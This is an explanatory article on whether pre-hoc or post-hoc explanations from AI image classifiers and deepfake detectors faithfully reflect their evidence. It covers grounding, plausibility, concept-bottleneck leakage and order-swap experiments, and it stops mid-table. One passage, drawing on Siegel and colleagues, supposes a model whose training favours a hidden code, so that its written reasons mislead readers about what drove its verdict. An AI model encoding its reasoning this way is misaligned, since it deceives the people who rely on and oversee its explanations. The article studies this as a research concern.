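# Pre-hoc and post-hoc explanations for AI image classifiers, and whether either is faithful to the evidence

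## What it means to explain a verdict before or after reaching it

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label, or verdict, such as "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray or "AI-generated" for a photograph. Many classifiers now also output reasons for the verdict, called an explanation. An explanation may be sentences, a box or mask on the image, or a coloured overlay that marks the parts with the most influence on the verdict.

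People who act on a verdict often have to defend it. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), an online marketplace that rejects a customer's review photo as fake may have to justify the rejection on appeal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote *EviDet* with courts and journalistic fact-checkers in mind. These users need an explanation that accurately describes both the image and how the classifier reached its verdict, and a fluent paragraph may do neither. Some researchers hope to improve explanations by having the classifier write its reasons before its verdict, so that the reasons can inform the verdict.

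### One photo, two orders

In an invented example, a detector of AI-generated images receives a photo of a street in late afternoon, with shopfronts, a cyclist and a row of bollards. It outputs the verdict "AI-generated", the sentence "the shadow at the lower left is wrong", and a box around the shadow of one bollard. Together, the sentence and the box make a localisation claim, which is a claim that the evidence lies in a particular region of the image.

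An explanation is pre-hoc if the detector produces the sentence and the box first, then computes the verdict with that text among its inputs. It is post-hoc if the detector reaches the verdict first and writes the sentence afterwards. The user sees the same output either way.

Some image classifiers explain a verdict before reaching it, and others explain it afterward. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (Hopf, Wu and Timofte, 2026) trains a detector that can describe possible traces of manipulation and then answer whether the image is a deepfake. The training rewarded the right answer and the right format. It included no example descriptions to imitate, and no reward depended on whether a description was true of the image.

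Dragar, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection*, use the opposite order, with separate programs for the verdict and the explanation. A group of vision models first decides whether the image is real or fake. A language model that can process images then receives the picture with a prompt that asks for visible inconsistencies if the decision was "fake", or signs of authenticity if it was "real". The detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) separates the two steps further. A classifier fixes the verdict without generating any text, and the system writes an explanation only on request, from a prompt that already contains the verdict as a word.

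Most written explanations of this kind come from a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text as input and writes text. It converts the image into a list of numerical vectors and places them beside the words of the prompt. It then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the input and repeats the process. A mask in the network prevents each token from drawing on any token that comes after it, as Ambsdorf (2022) describes in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*. The verdict is one of these tokens. Hopf, Wu and Timofte turn the verdict into a score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at its position.

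Let *x* be the image, *v* the verdict and *e* the explanation. A pre-hoc system draws *e* from p(*e* | *x*) and then *v* from p(*v* | *x*, *e*). A post-hoc system draws *v* from p(*v* | *x*) and then *e* from p(*e* | *x*, *v*). Only a pre-hoc explanation can influence the verdict, and even then it may not, because the system also receives the image, which may be enough to determine the verdict on its own.

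### Three questions about one shadow

A sceptical reader of the detector's output could ask whether the shadow really is wrong. This question is about grounding, the degree to which an explanation is true of the image. The reader can answer it using the photo, the position of the sun and some geometry, without access to the detector. Medical researchers use other names for the same property. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) call it explanation correctness. They had three radiologists rate it on a seven-point scale for explanations of chest X-rays.

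The reader could also ask whether the shadow produced the verdict, which is a question about the detector. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Testing the explanation's faithfulness requires changing the shadow, or the text about it, and checking whether the verdict changes, because examining the photo more closely cannot show what the detector relied on. Zhang and colleagues call a visible trace that may indicate manipulation an artifact, and call it evidence only once a test shows that it supports the detector's prediction.

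Plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, is how convincing the explanation is to people. One finds out by asking them.

An explanation can have one of the three properties without the other two. In a variant of the street photo, the bollard's shadow really is wrong, but only by a few degrees, and the verdict rests on something else, such as the file's compression history. An explanation that cites the shadow is grounded, because a surveyor could demonstrate the error. It is not plausible, because an ordinary reader sees a normal shadow, and it is not faithful, because the verdict does not depend on the shadow. A detector could realistically rely on compression, since real and generated images often reach a training collection by different routes. According to *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, a detector can score perfectly using that difference alone.

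In another case, the shadow is correct. It points away from its neighbours because the pavement slopes there, as anyone who looks at the box can see. But the detector learned in training to respond strongly to long, soft shadows, and when someone repaints this one, the verdict changes to "real". The explanation correctly identifies the shadow as the cause of the verdict, so it is faithful in that respect, even though the shadow is not wrong and the reader is not persuaded. A developer would find the explanation useful because it exposes a defect in the detector.

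In the final case, the shadow is still correct, but the verdict depends on faint pixel statistics across the whole frame. The reader looks at the box, finds the shadow a little odd because it has been pointed out, and accepts the verdict. The explanation is plausible, but it is neither accurate about the image nor faithful to the basis of the verdict. Zhang and colleagues use the term "forensic hallucination" for citing an artifact that is absent from the image. They say this happens partly because, as a language model generates a longer passage, the image has less influence on the next word and common phrasing has more, which produces stock claims such as "inconsistent lighting".

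An explanation can also be grounded and plausible without being faithful, which is easy to miss. For example, an explanation may cite a shadow that is visibly wrong, and the reader may agree that it is wrong, even though the detector never used it. Ambsdorf quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu that covers this case. An objectively correct explanation need not be faithful, because a sound argument for the right answer does not depend on how the model reached it.

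Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one, and human ratings measure plausibility instead. They also reject comparing explanations with reasons that people have written down as correct, since a faithful explanation of a mistaken verdict should look mistaken. They argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree, for a given model and task or for a given kind of input, rather than treated as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two diverge.

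Those degrees are hard to measure because the decision process cannot be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary by task or model. Plausibility is much easier to train for. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that explanations from current language models favour plausibility, and suggests that training on human preferences may work against faithful explanations. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that training a detector on reference explanations changes how its forensic account is phrased but not how faithful the account is to the detector's evidence.

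### When the explanation is a heatmap

The detector in the example could have explained its verdict with a saliency map instead of text. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's output. Kayser and colleagues describe saliency maps as the most common form of explanation in medical imaging. They made theirs with Grad-CAM, a common method that combines the classifier's internal feature maps, weighting each by how strongly it affects the score for the chosen label.

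The same three questions apply to a heatmap, even though it looks more like a measurement than a sentence does. Jacovi and Goldberg treat heatmaps as testable claims about which parts of the input matter most to the decision. If the map highlights the bollard's shadow, erasing the shadow should change the verdict.

Detectors of AI-generated images are particularly hard to explain with heatmaps. In a photo of a dog, the evidence for "dog" is mostly where the dog is. But the evidence that an image is synthetic may be a statistical pattern spread over the whole frame, as *Explaining AI-Image Detection* points out, with no compact object to outline. A heatmap that neatly traces a bollard and its shadow may therefore look right without showing what caused the verdict. The study accepted an explanation only if it reliably beat the best trivial control, and it did not demonstrate a faithful one.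 Its images were marketplace review photos, so the result does not rule out faithful heatmaps elsewhere.

### Post-hoc, ante-hoc and pre-hoc

The field's vocabulary is older than models that write out their reasons, and it can mislead. Most surveys classify explanation methods by their timing relative to the model's training. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines post-hoc methods as those applied after training. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, makes the same distinction and classifies saliency maps as post-hoc.

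The opposite term in this older scheme is ante-hoc, which usually describes a model designed to be interpretable. The survey's example is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts human-readable features from the image, such as red wing colour, and computes the label from them. Carloni applied another design, a network that classifies breast masses by comparing parts of the image with typical parts it has learned. Some authors call all such models inherently interpretable, but the survey uses that phrase only for models that need no special intervention in their design.

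Pre-hoc and post-hoc, as the street photo illustrates them, refer to the order in which a system generates its explanation and verdict for a single image. A vision-language model that writes about the shadow and then answers "yes" gives a pre-hoc explanation, but the model is not ante-hoc in the usual sense, because its inner workings are as opaque as those of any large network.

The two schemes can classify the same text in opposite ways. Kayser and colleagues' X-ray model predicts a finding, then uses that finding as one of its inputs when it writes a justification. The justification is therefore post-hoc by order of generation. But the paper classes it under self-explaining models, because the model learned to write explanations during training, and reserves "post-hoc" for the saliency maps.

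Many papers avoid the clash by naming the order, as predict-then-explain or explain-then-predict. Explain-then-predict also has a stricter meaning, described by Ambsdorf, in which a separate model predicts the label from the explanation alone. A detector that writes its explanation first but still has access to the photo when it answers does not meet that condition.

In research on hallucination, "faithfulness" often means fidelity to what the user supplied, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. For an image classifier, that is close to grounding. A paper can therefore report better "faithfulness" because the text matches the image, without testing whether the text reflects how the model reached its verdict.

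Jacovi and Goldberg say that a label such as "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification like any other. Their example is attention, the set of weights by which a network combines information from different parts of its input. Researchers once read these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

When a detector attributes its verdict to a shadow in a photo, the shadow itself may have influenced the verdict, or the sentence about the shadow may have done so once it was written. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) gives these two ideas separate names. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making process. Causal faithfulness also requires the prediction to depend on the written reasoning.

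To measure the explanatory kind, the researchers changed the input and checked whether the explanation mentioned the change. Their experiments used only text. In one, a language model was told that four horses were pulling a carriage and asked whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. The model gave 75% to "neutral", meaning that the text did not settle the matter. When the researchers inserted the word "joyous" before "horses", the model gave 94% to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the new word, saying that because the horses were joyous, they were not scrawny.

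Mentioning the cause of a verdict is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation that repeats the entire input will always mention the cause. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little influence. The same problem arises with explanations of image verdicts. A paragraph that lists the shadow, the cyclist's hands, the shop signs and the reflections may well include whatever led to the verdict without showing which item it was.

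This kind of test works whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. If the shadow led the detector to "AI-generated" and the detector then wrote about the shadow, the post-hoc sentence is an accurate report. But it can't be causally faithful, because the detector had already reached its verdict. For causal faithfulness, Siegel and colleagues require at a minimum that the explanation come before the prediction.

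An explanation written before the verdict may or may not influence it, and even one that does can be inaccurate. Siegel and colleagues observe that a model may use words differently from people, either because their meanings drift gradually or because some pressure in training favours a hidden code. For example, a detector might write "the shadow is wrong" whenever it picks up the pixel pattern of a certain image generator. Deleting that sentence would change the verdict, so the verdict depends on it, but a reader who took the sentence literally would be misled about the evidence. Siegel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring dependence and accuracy separately.

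### Wrong verdicts with convincing reasons

The distinctions matter most when the classifier is wrong. Dragar and colleagues acknowledge that after an incorrect decision, their system's explainer produces evidence for the wrong class. If the vision models mistake a genuine street photo for a fake, the language model is then prompted for visible inconsistencies in a picture that has none, and it supplies some. Zhang and colleagues argue that a wrong verdict with convincing but unsupported reasons is harder to catch, and more damaging, than one given without reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier made a similar argument about a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and assumes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning.

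Neither paper tested this on people, but Kayser and colleagues did, with 85 doctors and medical students who each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. The advice was right 70% of the time and came alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, or with both. When the advice was wrong, participants who had only the written explanation were less accurate than those who had only the map (by 6.2%) or both (by 7.3%). The effect was strongest when the advice was wrong but radiologists had rated the explanation as comparatively correct. In those cases, statements grounded in the X-ray supported a mistaken finding, and participants with written explanations were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than participants without any explanation. Participants also preferred the written explanations to the maps, and judged the version with maps less accurate, although the classifier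 was the same throughout.

Other studies find weaker or more uneven effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations did make people's reliance on the AI more appropriate overall, but according to the paper, this does not establish that they helped anyone tell good advice from bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found written explanations most persuasive to people who had not used AI before, whether or not the AI was right. The danger that Zhang and colleagues describe is real in at least one clinical setting, but its size seems to depend on the task and the reader.

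Studies like these measure how explanations affect people, so even a good result would not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in the answer.

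## What the order of generation can and cannot guarantee

The case for having a classifier explain itself first rests on how language models produce text. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole output is a product with one factor per token. Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *The Regularizing Power of Language-Training Deepfake Detectors*, state this for an image *x*, a prompt *t* and an output *o*. For *n* tokens, it comes to:

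p(*o* | *x*, *t*) = p(*o*₁ | *x*, *t*) × p(*o*₂ | *x*, *t*, *o*₁) × … × p(*o*ₙ | *x*, *t*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ₋₁)

If the verdict is the first token, its probability depends only on the image and the prompt. The probability of every later token also depends on the verdict, so the verdict shapes the whole explanation. After the word "fake", the model is likely to list flaws whether or not the image has any. Hopf and colleagues warn that this order can lead to hallucination, and they conclude that the explanation has to come first.

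Under the formula, a post-hoc explanation cannot influence the verdict, but a pre-hoc explanation might not influence it either. Putting the explanation first also does not remove the pressure to invent flaws, because asking the model for signs of manipulation suggests that there are some.

### An explanation that comes first and changes nothing

A pre-hoc system could write many different explanations *e* for the same image. The overall probability of a verdict *v* is an average over all of them:

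P(*v* | *x*) = Σₑ P(*e* | *x*) P(*v* | *x*, *e*)

We get the overall probability of a verdict by multiplying, for each explanation, the probability that the model writes it by the probability that the model then gives that verdict, and adding the results. Suppose two detectors receive the street photo with the bollard, and each can write only one of two sentences about it. The numbers are invented.

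| Sentence | Probability of writing it | P("AI-generated") after it, detector A | P("AI-generated") after it, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The shadow at the lower left is wrong" | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| "The shadows all agree" | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Overall | | 0.97 | 0.97 |

For detector A, the sum is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.97, which is 0.97. The explanation comes before the verdict but doesn't affect it. Replacing the sentence about the wrong shadow with its opposite leaves the probability of "AI-generated" at 0.97. For detector B, the sum is 0.96 × 1.00 + 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.97, but the same replacement cuts the probability of "AI-generated" from 1.00 to 0.25.

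A user who sees one output from each detector will almost always get the same sentence and verdict from both. A post-hoc system could even produce every pairing of sentence and verdict exactly as often as detector B does. It would answer "AI-generated" 97% of the time and follow that answer with the first sentence in 99 cases out of 100. The other 3% of the time, it would answer "real" and write the second sentence. Its verdict would never depend on the sentence, but this difference from detector B appears only when someone changes the sentence, keeps the photo fixed and lets the system answer again.

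When Hopf and colleagues' model answers after writing an explanation, the probability of its answer is almost always close to 0% or 100%. This doesn't show which detector theirs resembles. Such extreme probabilities would be expected if the explanation had determined the answer, as in detector B, but they could also occur if the image alone had determined it.

Their view of the task gives some reason to expect explanations that don't affect the answer. In a long calculation, a model writes down intermediate results that it needs for the next step. Detecting a deepfake is "not inherently a multi-step process", they write, and a single pass through the network can produce the answer. They treat the written reasoning chiefly as a training exercise that steers the model towards features it can describe, and a version trained in the opposite order did somewhat worse. In their main accuracy tests,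 the model gave one-word answers with no explanation.

The formula also applies to individual images. The same detector could behave like A on a crude fake, where the image alone determines the verdict, and like B on a difficult one. Detector B's dependence on the explanation may also be trivial. If the explanation begins "this image is clearly synthetic", the final verdict will closely follow the text, but only because the first line already states the verdict.

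### Closing the direct path from image to verdict

Detector A can reach a verdict without using its explanation because the image affects the verdict directly as well as through the explanation. Some designs remove the direct route, so the verdict depends on the explanation by construction. In the formula, P(*v* | *e*) then replaces P(*v* | *x*, *e*).

*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system for a task that pairs a photo with a sentence. The system has to decide whether the photo shows that the sentence is true, shows that it is false, or leaves the question open. One network looks at the photo and the sentence and writes an explanation. A second network, trained separately, predicts the label from the explanation alone.

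The system was slightly less accurate than a comparable network that gave no explanations, scoring 69.40% against 72.52%, averaged over the three labels. The loss seems to arise in generating the explanations, because the system's second network reached 90.55% when it worked from the dataset's human-written ones.

Do and colleagues then judged by hand whether the generated explanations gave relevant reasons for the correct label. They found 35% relevant, compared with 20% for a companion system that predicted the label first. This gap may not come from explaining first, because the two systems differed in more than order. The researchers selected the label-first system for the accuracy of its labels, but they trained the other system's text generator on explanations alone and selected it for how well it predicted human-written text. The training data was also noisy. People had originally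 written most of the explanations about captions, and in a sample of 100 only 57% were relevant to the photos. The researchers also point out that relevance does not show whether an explanation reflects the model's inner workings.

One of their examples shows how little a closed path can guarantee. In the training data, explanations for the undecided label often took the form "Just because … doesn't mean …". For one photo, the first network wrote a sentence in that form that was irrelevant to the picture, and the second network still chose the correct label. The phrase alone may have been enough to predict the label. The choice of label depended entirely on the text, as the design requires, but probably not on anything the text said about the photo.

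*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a current version of the idea, tries to block such shortcuts. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image. A filter replaces class names and broader category terms with a neutral phrase such as "the object", and a text classifier predicts the class from the filtered captions, without receiving any pixels. The captioning model is frozen, so it cannot learn a private code that would help the classifier while the classifier is trained. To find out which phrases mattered, Cagliyan and colleagues delete each candidate phrase and measure how far the class score falls.

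The claim that the design is leakage-free by construction is true of the route from pixels to classifier, but the captions may still be wrong. A captioner that recognises a species of bird could describe the species' usual plumage, whether or not it is visible in the photo. The classifier would then rely on the words "yellow breast", and the explanation would correctly report this, even though the picture shows no yellow breast.

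The effect on accuracy varies. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) reports that a language-based classifier outperformed two standard image networks on an ordinary classification task. Researchers have generally expected a classifier that works from descriptions to do worse than one that uses the image directly, because putting an image into words discards information. Recognising everyday objects may be a favourable case, since people already have names for the features that distinguish them.

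Some systems only appear to close the direct path. In *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024), a network writes an explanation and a classifier predicts the label from it, but the main version of the classifier also receives a numerical encoding of the image to make up for whatever the text omits. The verdict can therefore bypass the text as easily as in detector A. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) goes further. Its model learns concepts during training, and a penalty pushes the label implied by those concepts to agree with the model's own prediction. But the reported accuracy is for the main network's predictions alone, and erasing every concept would leave those predictions unchanged, even though the method is "ante-hoc" in the sense of building explanation into training.

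### Concept bottlenecks for deepfakes

Free-text explanations can contain many kinds of hints about a model's answer. A concept bottleneck model limits the explanation to a score for each feature on a fixed list. *DF-CBM* (Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to deepfaked faces.

The researchers began with written descriptions of artifacts from three existing datasets. A language model broke the descriptions into short concepts, grouped the duplicates and matched each concept to the parts of the face where it could appear. After the researchers dropped concepts with fewer than 750 training examples, six remained. The detector scores each concept from 0 to 1, based mainly on the relevant patches of the image. The verdict is a weighted sum of the six scores plus a constant. For example, a distorted mouth with a weight of 2 and a score of 0.8 would add 1.6 to the evidence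 for "fake", and a user can read that contribution directly.

Tsoumplekas and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Averaged over eight manipulation methods absent from training, their detector scored 0.897, compared with 0.978 for the best detector without a bottleneck. Removing the bottleneck from their own design lowered the score to 0.884, so the six concepts do not seem to cause the lower performance. The detector's other components, or its smaller set of annotated training images, could explain the gap.

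They also changed the concept scores of misclassified images one at a time, pushing each to an extreme of its normal range, and showed two examples in which the verdict became correct. Because the verdict is a weighted sum, changing any score with a nonzero weight always changes it. The test therefore confirms that the verdict depends on a number labelled "mouth", but it cannot show that the number measures anything about the mouth.

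### Concept scores that carry hidden information

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is this gap between a score and its label. Suppose a detector gives "odd shadow" a score of 0.81 for nearly every fake and 0.79 for nearly every genuine photo. A reader sees the label "odd shadow" in both cases, but a classifier with a threshold at 0.80 can use the scores to tell the fakes from the genuine photos, which researchers call leakage.

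Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks if its predicted score has more mutual information with the label than its true value does, or if the score carries extra information about other concepts. Their medical example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts record. In training, the model may learn to encode information about spread in the grade score. A doctor who then corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

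Scores for meaningless concepts can also help a model predict the real task. In an experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), researchers labelled data with random concepts, trained one model to predict them, and trained a second to predict the real task from the first model's scores. The second model's accuracy rose as they added random concepts, and continuous scores always worked better than yes-or-no values.

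The most direct remedy is to round each score to yes or no and to train the concept predictor separately from the classifier. Parisini and colleagues say that such a model cannot leak by definition, because they count only information beyond the true concept values as leakage. This is compatible with the random-concept experiment, in which even yes-or-no values carried more and more information about the task, because a long enough list of true yes-or-no answers can identify an image. For a reader who wants reasons, a verdict that depends on the whole pattern of a hundred answers is not much better explained than one that depends on information hidden in the decimals of the scores. A list of six answers leaves far less room for this problem.

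*DF-CBM* has the short list but lacks the other protections, since its scores are continuous and the researchers trained the concepts and the verdict together. They do not report a test for leakage. On videos, their detector identified whether a named artifact was present with an average AUC of 0.772, well below the 0.897 for the verdict. Leakage could produce this difference, but so could other factors. Six weak signals can add up to a stronger one, the two figures come from different test sets, and annotators had probably missed some of the artifacts in the fakes.

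*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that shuffles the concepts and measures the remaining accuracy. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for a dataset with ten classes. Another test replaces the predicted concept values with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the predicted values were carrying extra information. The new model in that study showed no sign of leakage, while an older kind that uses continuous scores leaked strongly.

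A low leakage score can still mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures to four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image without using its concepts. Any test for leakage therefore also needs a test of whether the concepts affect the prediction at all.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is not always harmful. Lists of concepts are almost never complete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will make avoidable mistakes. In one experiment, a bird species classifier with only 22 concepts and almost no leakage was right 47.61% of the time. Another classifier with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values that could carry any information was right 73.31% of the time.

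The second model was also trained to predict the species correctly from the true concept values. It responded better than the first model when someone corrected its concepts. It also used them in a similar way, since an average of 4.31 of the five values that weighed most heavily for a species were the same in both models, nearly as many as two non-leaky models shared (4.45). Without the extra training objective, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is worth more than an equally partial one from a poor model.

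This is a good argument for building such models, and it shows that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly. But much of the improvement in accuracy comes from the unnamed values, and someone reading a single verdict cannot tell from the list of concepts whether those values decided it.

### Evidence that resists description

Deepfake detection is especially hard to explain in words because some of the best evidence has no everyday name. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025) isolated this kind of evidence in *Seeing Before Reasoning* by passing real photos through the part of an image generator that compresses and reconstructs pictures. Each copy shows the same scene as the original, with no extra fingers or impossible shadows, but it carries faint pixel-level traces of the reconstruction that people cannot see.

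The researchers then trained a vision-language model to tell originals from copies. They adjusted only the part that processes images, left the language part frozen and asked for a one-word answer. Average accuracy on seven test sets rose from 22.89% to 90.28%. The starting figure was low because four of the sets contained only fakes, and the untrained model classified nearly all of them as real. The training taught the model no new words for what it detects, so if a user asks it to explain a verdict, it can use only the vocabulary it already had, which is about shadows, hands and textures.

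Such a model could write about the shadow before answering, and the pixel traces would still directly influence its verdict. If the verdict could depend only on the written explanation, the model would have to rely on what it can describe and discard other evidence that helps it classify images correctly.

Hopf and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their own detector, which combines a general image encoder with a specialist deepfake detector. The language model can describe the features from the general encoder but not those from the specialist detector. It learns that certain specialist features indicate a fake, but cannot identify which ones represent a blended edge and which a shift in colour. The explanation must therefore use the general features, while the verdict can use both. The researchers expect their training to favour evidence that the model can describe, but say that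 when it answers without an explanation, it can also use evidence it cannot describe.

A detector may base its verdict on different evidence for different files. Compression, which social media sites apply to most uploads, destroys many pixel-level traces. Lin and colleagues' model, when trained on traces alone, was right only about 60% of the time on two collections of images from such sites. After a second round of training taught it to compare what an image shows with common-sense rules about the world, its accuracy rose to about 81% and 82%. A detector trained in both ways might rely mainly on pixel traces for a clean file and on a visible absurdity for a compressed one. If its explanation cites visible absurdities in both cases, it could be faithful for the compressed file but unfaithful for the clean one.

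A detector can also classify images well but explain its verdicts poorly. Lin and colleagues had a language model grade several detectors, and FakeVLM scored 4.09 for the correctness of its verdicts but only 2.34 for the factual accuracy of its explanations. They suggest that it may have degenerated into a simple binary classifier that also produces text.

### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation, and a reply

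If the order of generation guarantees so little and some evidence has no name, one option is to stop trying to explain opaque classifiers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends this for decisions with serious consequences. Her paper is mainly about explanations from a second model built to imitate the first.

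Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is inaccurate for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10%, so they cannot safely trust it in any given case.

Even perfect agreement with a model's outputs would not make an explanation faithful, because two models can reach the same outputs from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated the tool's scores and depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal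 history. Similarly, a second model could reproduce a detector's verdicts using shadows while the detector itself used compression.

Rudin also criticizes heatmaps because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one illustration, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a single photo of a dog.

Rudin's alternative is to use models that people can follow from start to finish. Rudin rejects the common objection that such models must be less accurate, calling it a myth. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. This evidence is strongest for data whose variables are already meaningful. Rudin believes that designers can build some interpretability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but acknowledges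 that interpretability is much harder to define for images. The results for birds and deepfakes suggest that interpretable image classifiers are sometimes less accurate.

The argument that explanations must be wrong shows only that an explanation simpler than the model cannot reproduce everything the model does. A narrower statement, such as "removing this shadow changes the classification", can be entirely true without reproducing the model.

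Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argue that they can still be useful. They note that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement. In their view, an explanation's value depends on what it enables people to do.

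Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. In another, radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's output alone, and experts with heatmaps were more likely to accept its correct advice and overrule its mistakes. They add that a post-hoc explanation, together with information about how developers built and tested the system, can help a doctor justify a decision. They accept that explanations can encourage overconfidence, and suggest countermeasures such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

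The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rudin asks whether an explanation reports what the model computed, while the reply is about whether it improves decisions. The evidence on decisions is mixed, since Kayser and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, doctors were less accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps. But if a heatmap reliably made radiologists more accurate, that would be a good reason to show it to them, whether or not it was faithful to what the model computed.

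The reply is weaker when someone wants to contest a verdict, as Hatherley and colleagues concede in a footnote. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of budget but is really afraid for their own role. Lack of budget is a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, suppose a marketplace rejects a customer's review photo over a shadow. The customer could go back to the street and measure the sun's angle to prove that the shadow is correct, but if the detector had relied on the file's compression history, its verdict would be the same.

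## Experiments that swap the order of explanation and verdict

The most direct way to test whether order matters is to ask the same model the same question about the same image in two runs, with the explanation before the verdict in one and after it in the other, and compare the verdicts. Detector A would give the same verdict in both runs because its verdict did not depend on its explanation, but a detector like B, whose verdict depends on its text, could give different ones.

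### One prompt in two orders

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested this swap on two open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, each with about seven billion parameters. Both runs used the same instructions and output format, except for the position of the explanation.

They used three sets of problems. A-OKVQA asks multiple-choice questions that need some outside knowledge, such as what the number 30 on a cake indicates. e-SNLI-VE, the photo-and-sentence task that Do and colleagues used, has the labels entailment (true), contradiction (false) and neutral (undecided). Winoground pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order, and the model has to match them.

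Besides accuracy, the researchers computed a consistency score, the share of the *N* items on which both orders gave the same answer:

Consistency = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ 1[answer to item *i* with explanation first = answer to item *i* with answer first]

The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Each model was tested as released and again after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

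On the 1,075 easier A-OKVQA questions, order hardly mattered. Qwen was right 86.2% of the time when it explained first and 87.8% when it answered first. On the 70 hard questions, Qwen did better explaining first (80.0% against 75.7%) and LLaVA did worse (65.7% against 75.7%). These differences amount to only three questions for Qwen and seven for LLaVA, though Liang and colleagues interpret them as a clearer effect of order on difficult problems.

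e-SNLI-VE has more than 14,000 test items, so its results are firmer. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a model is right when it uses a label with how many of the true cases it finds. In each pair, the first number is for explaining first and the second for answering first.

| Correct label | Model | F1 as released | Agreement | F1 after fine-tuning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
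| Entailment | Qwen | 81.3 / 81.7 | 83.9% | 83.4 / 87.1 | 88.2% |
| Neutral | Qwen | 55.1 / 54.1 | 70.3% | 71.0 / 73.5 | 86.3% |
| Contradiction | Qwen | 79.2 / 52.1 | 58.1% | 87.4 / 88.4 | 93.5% |
| Entailment | LLaVA | 63.3 / 67.2 | 88.3% | 80.5 / 83.4 | 89.3% |
| Neutral | LLaVA | 14.2 / 11.4 | 69.0% | 67.6 / 72.6 | 75.5% |
| Contradiction | LLaVA | 62.4 / 75.6 | 63.5% | 83.5 / 86.4 | 92.4% |

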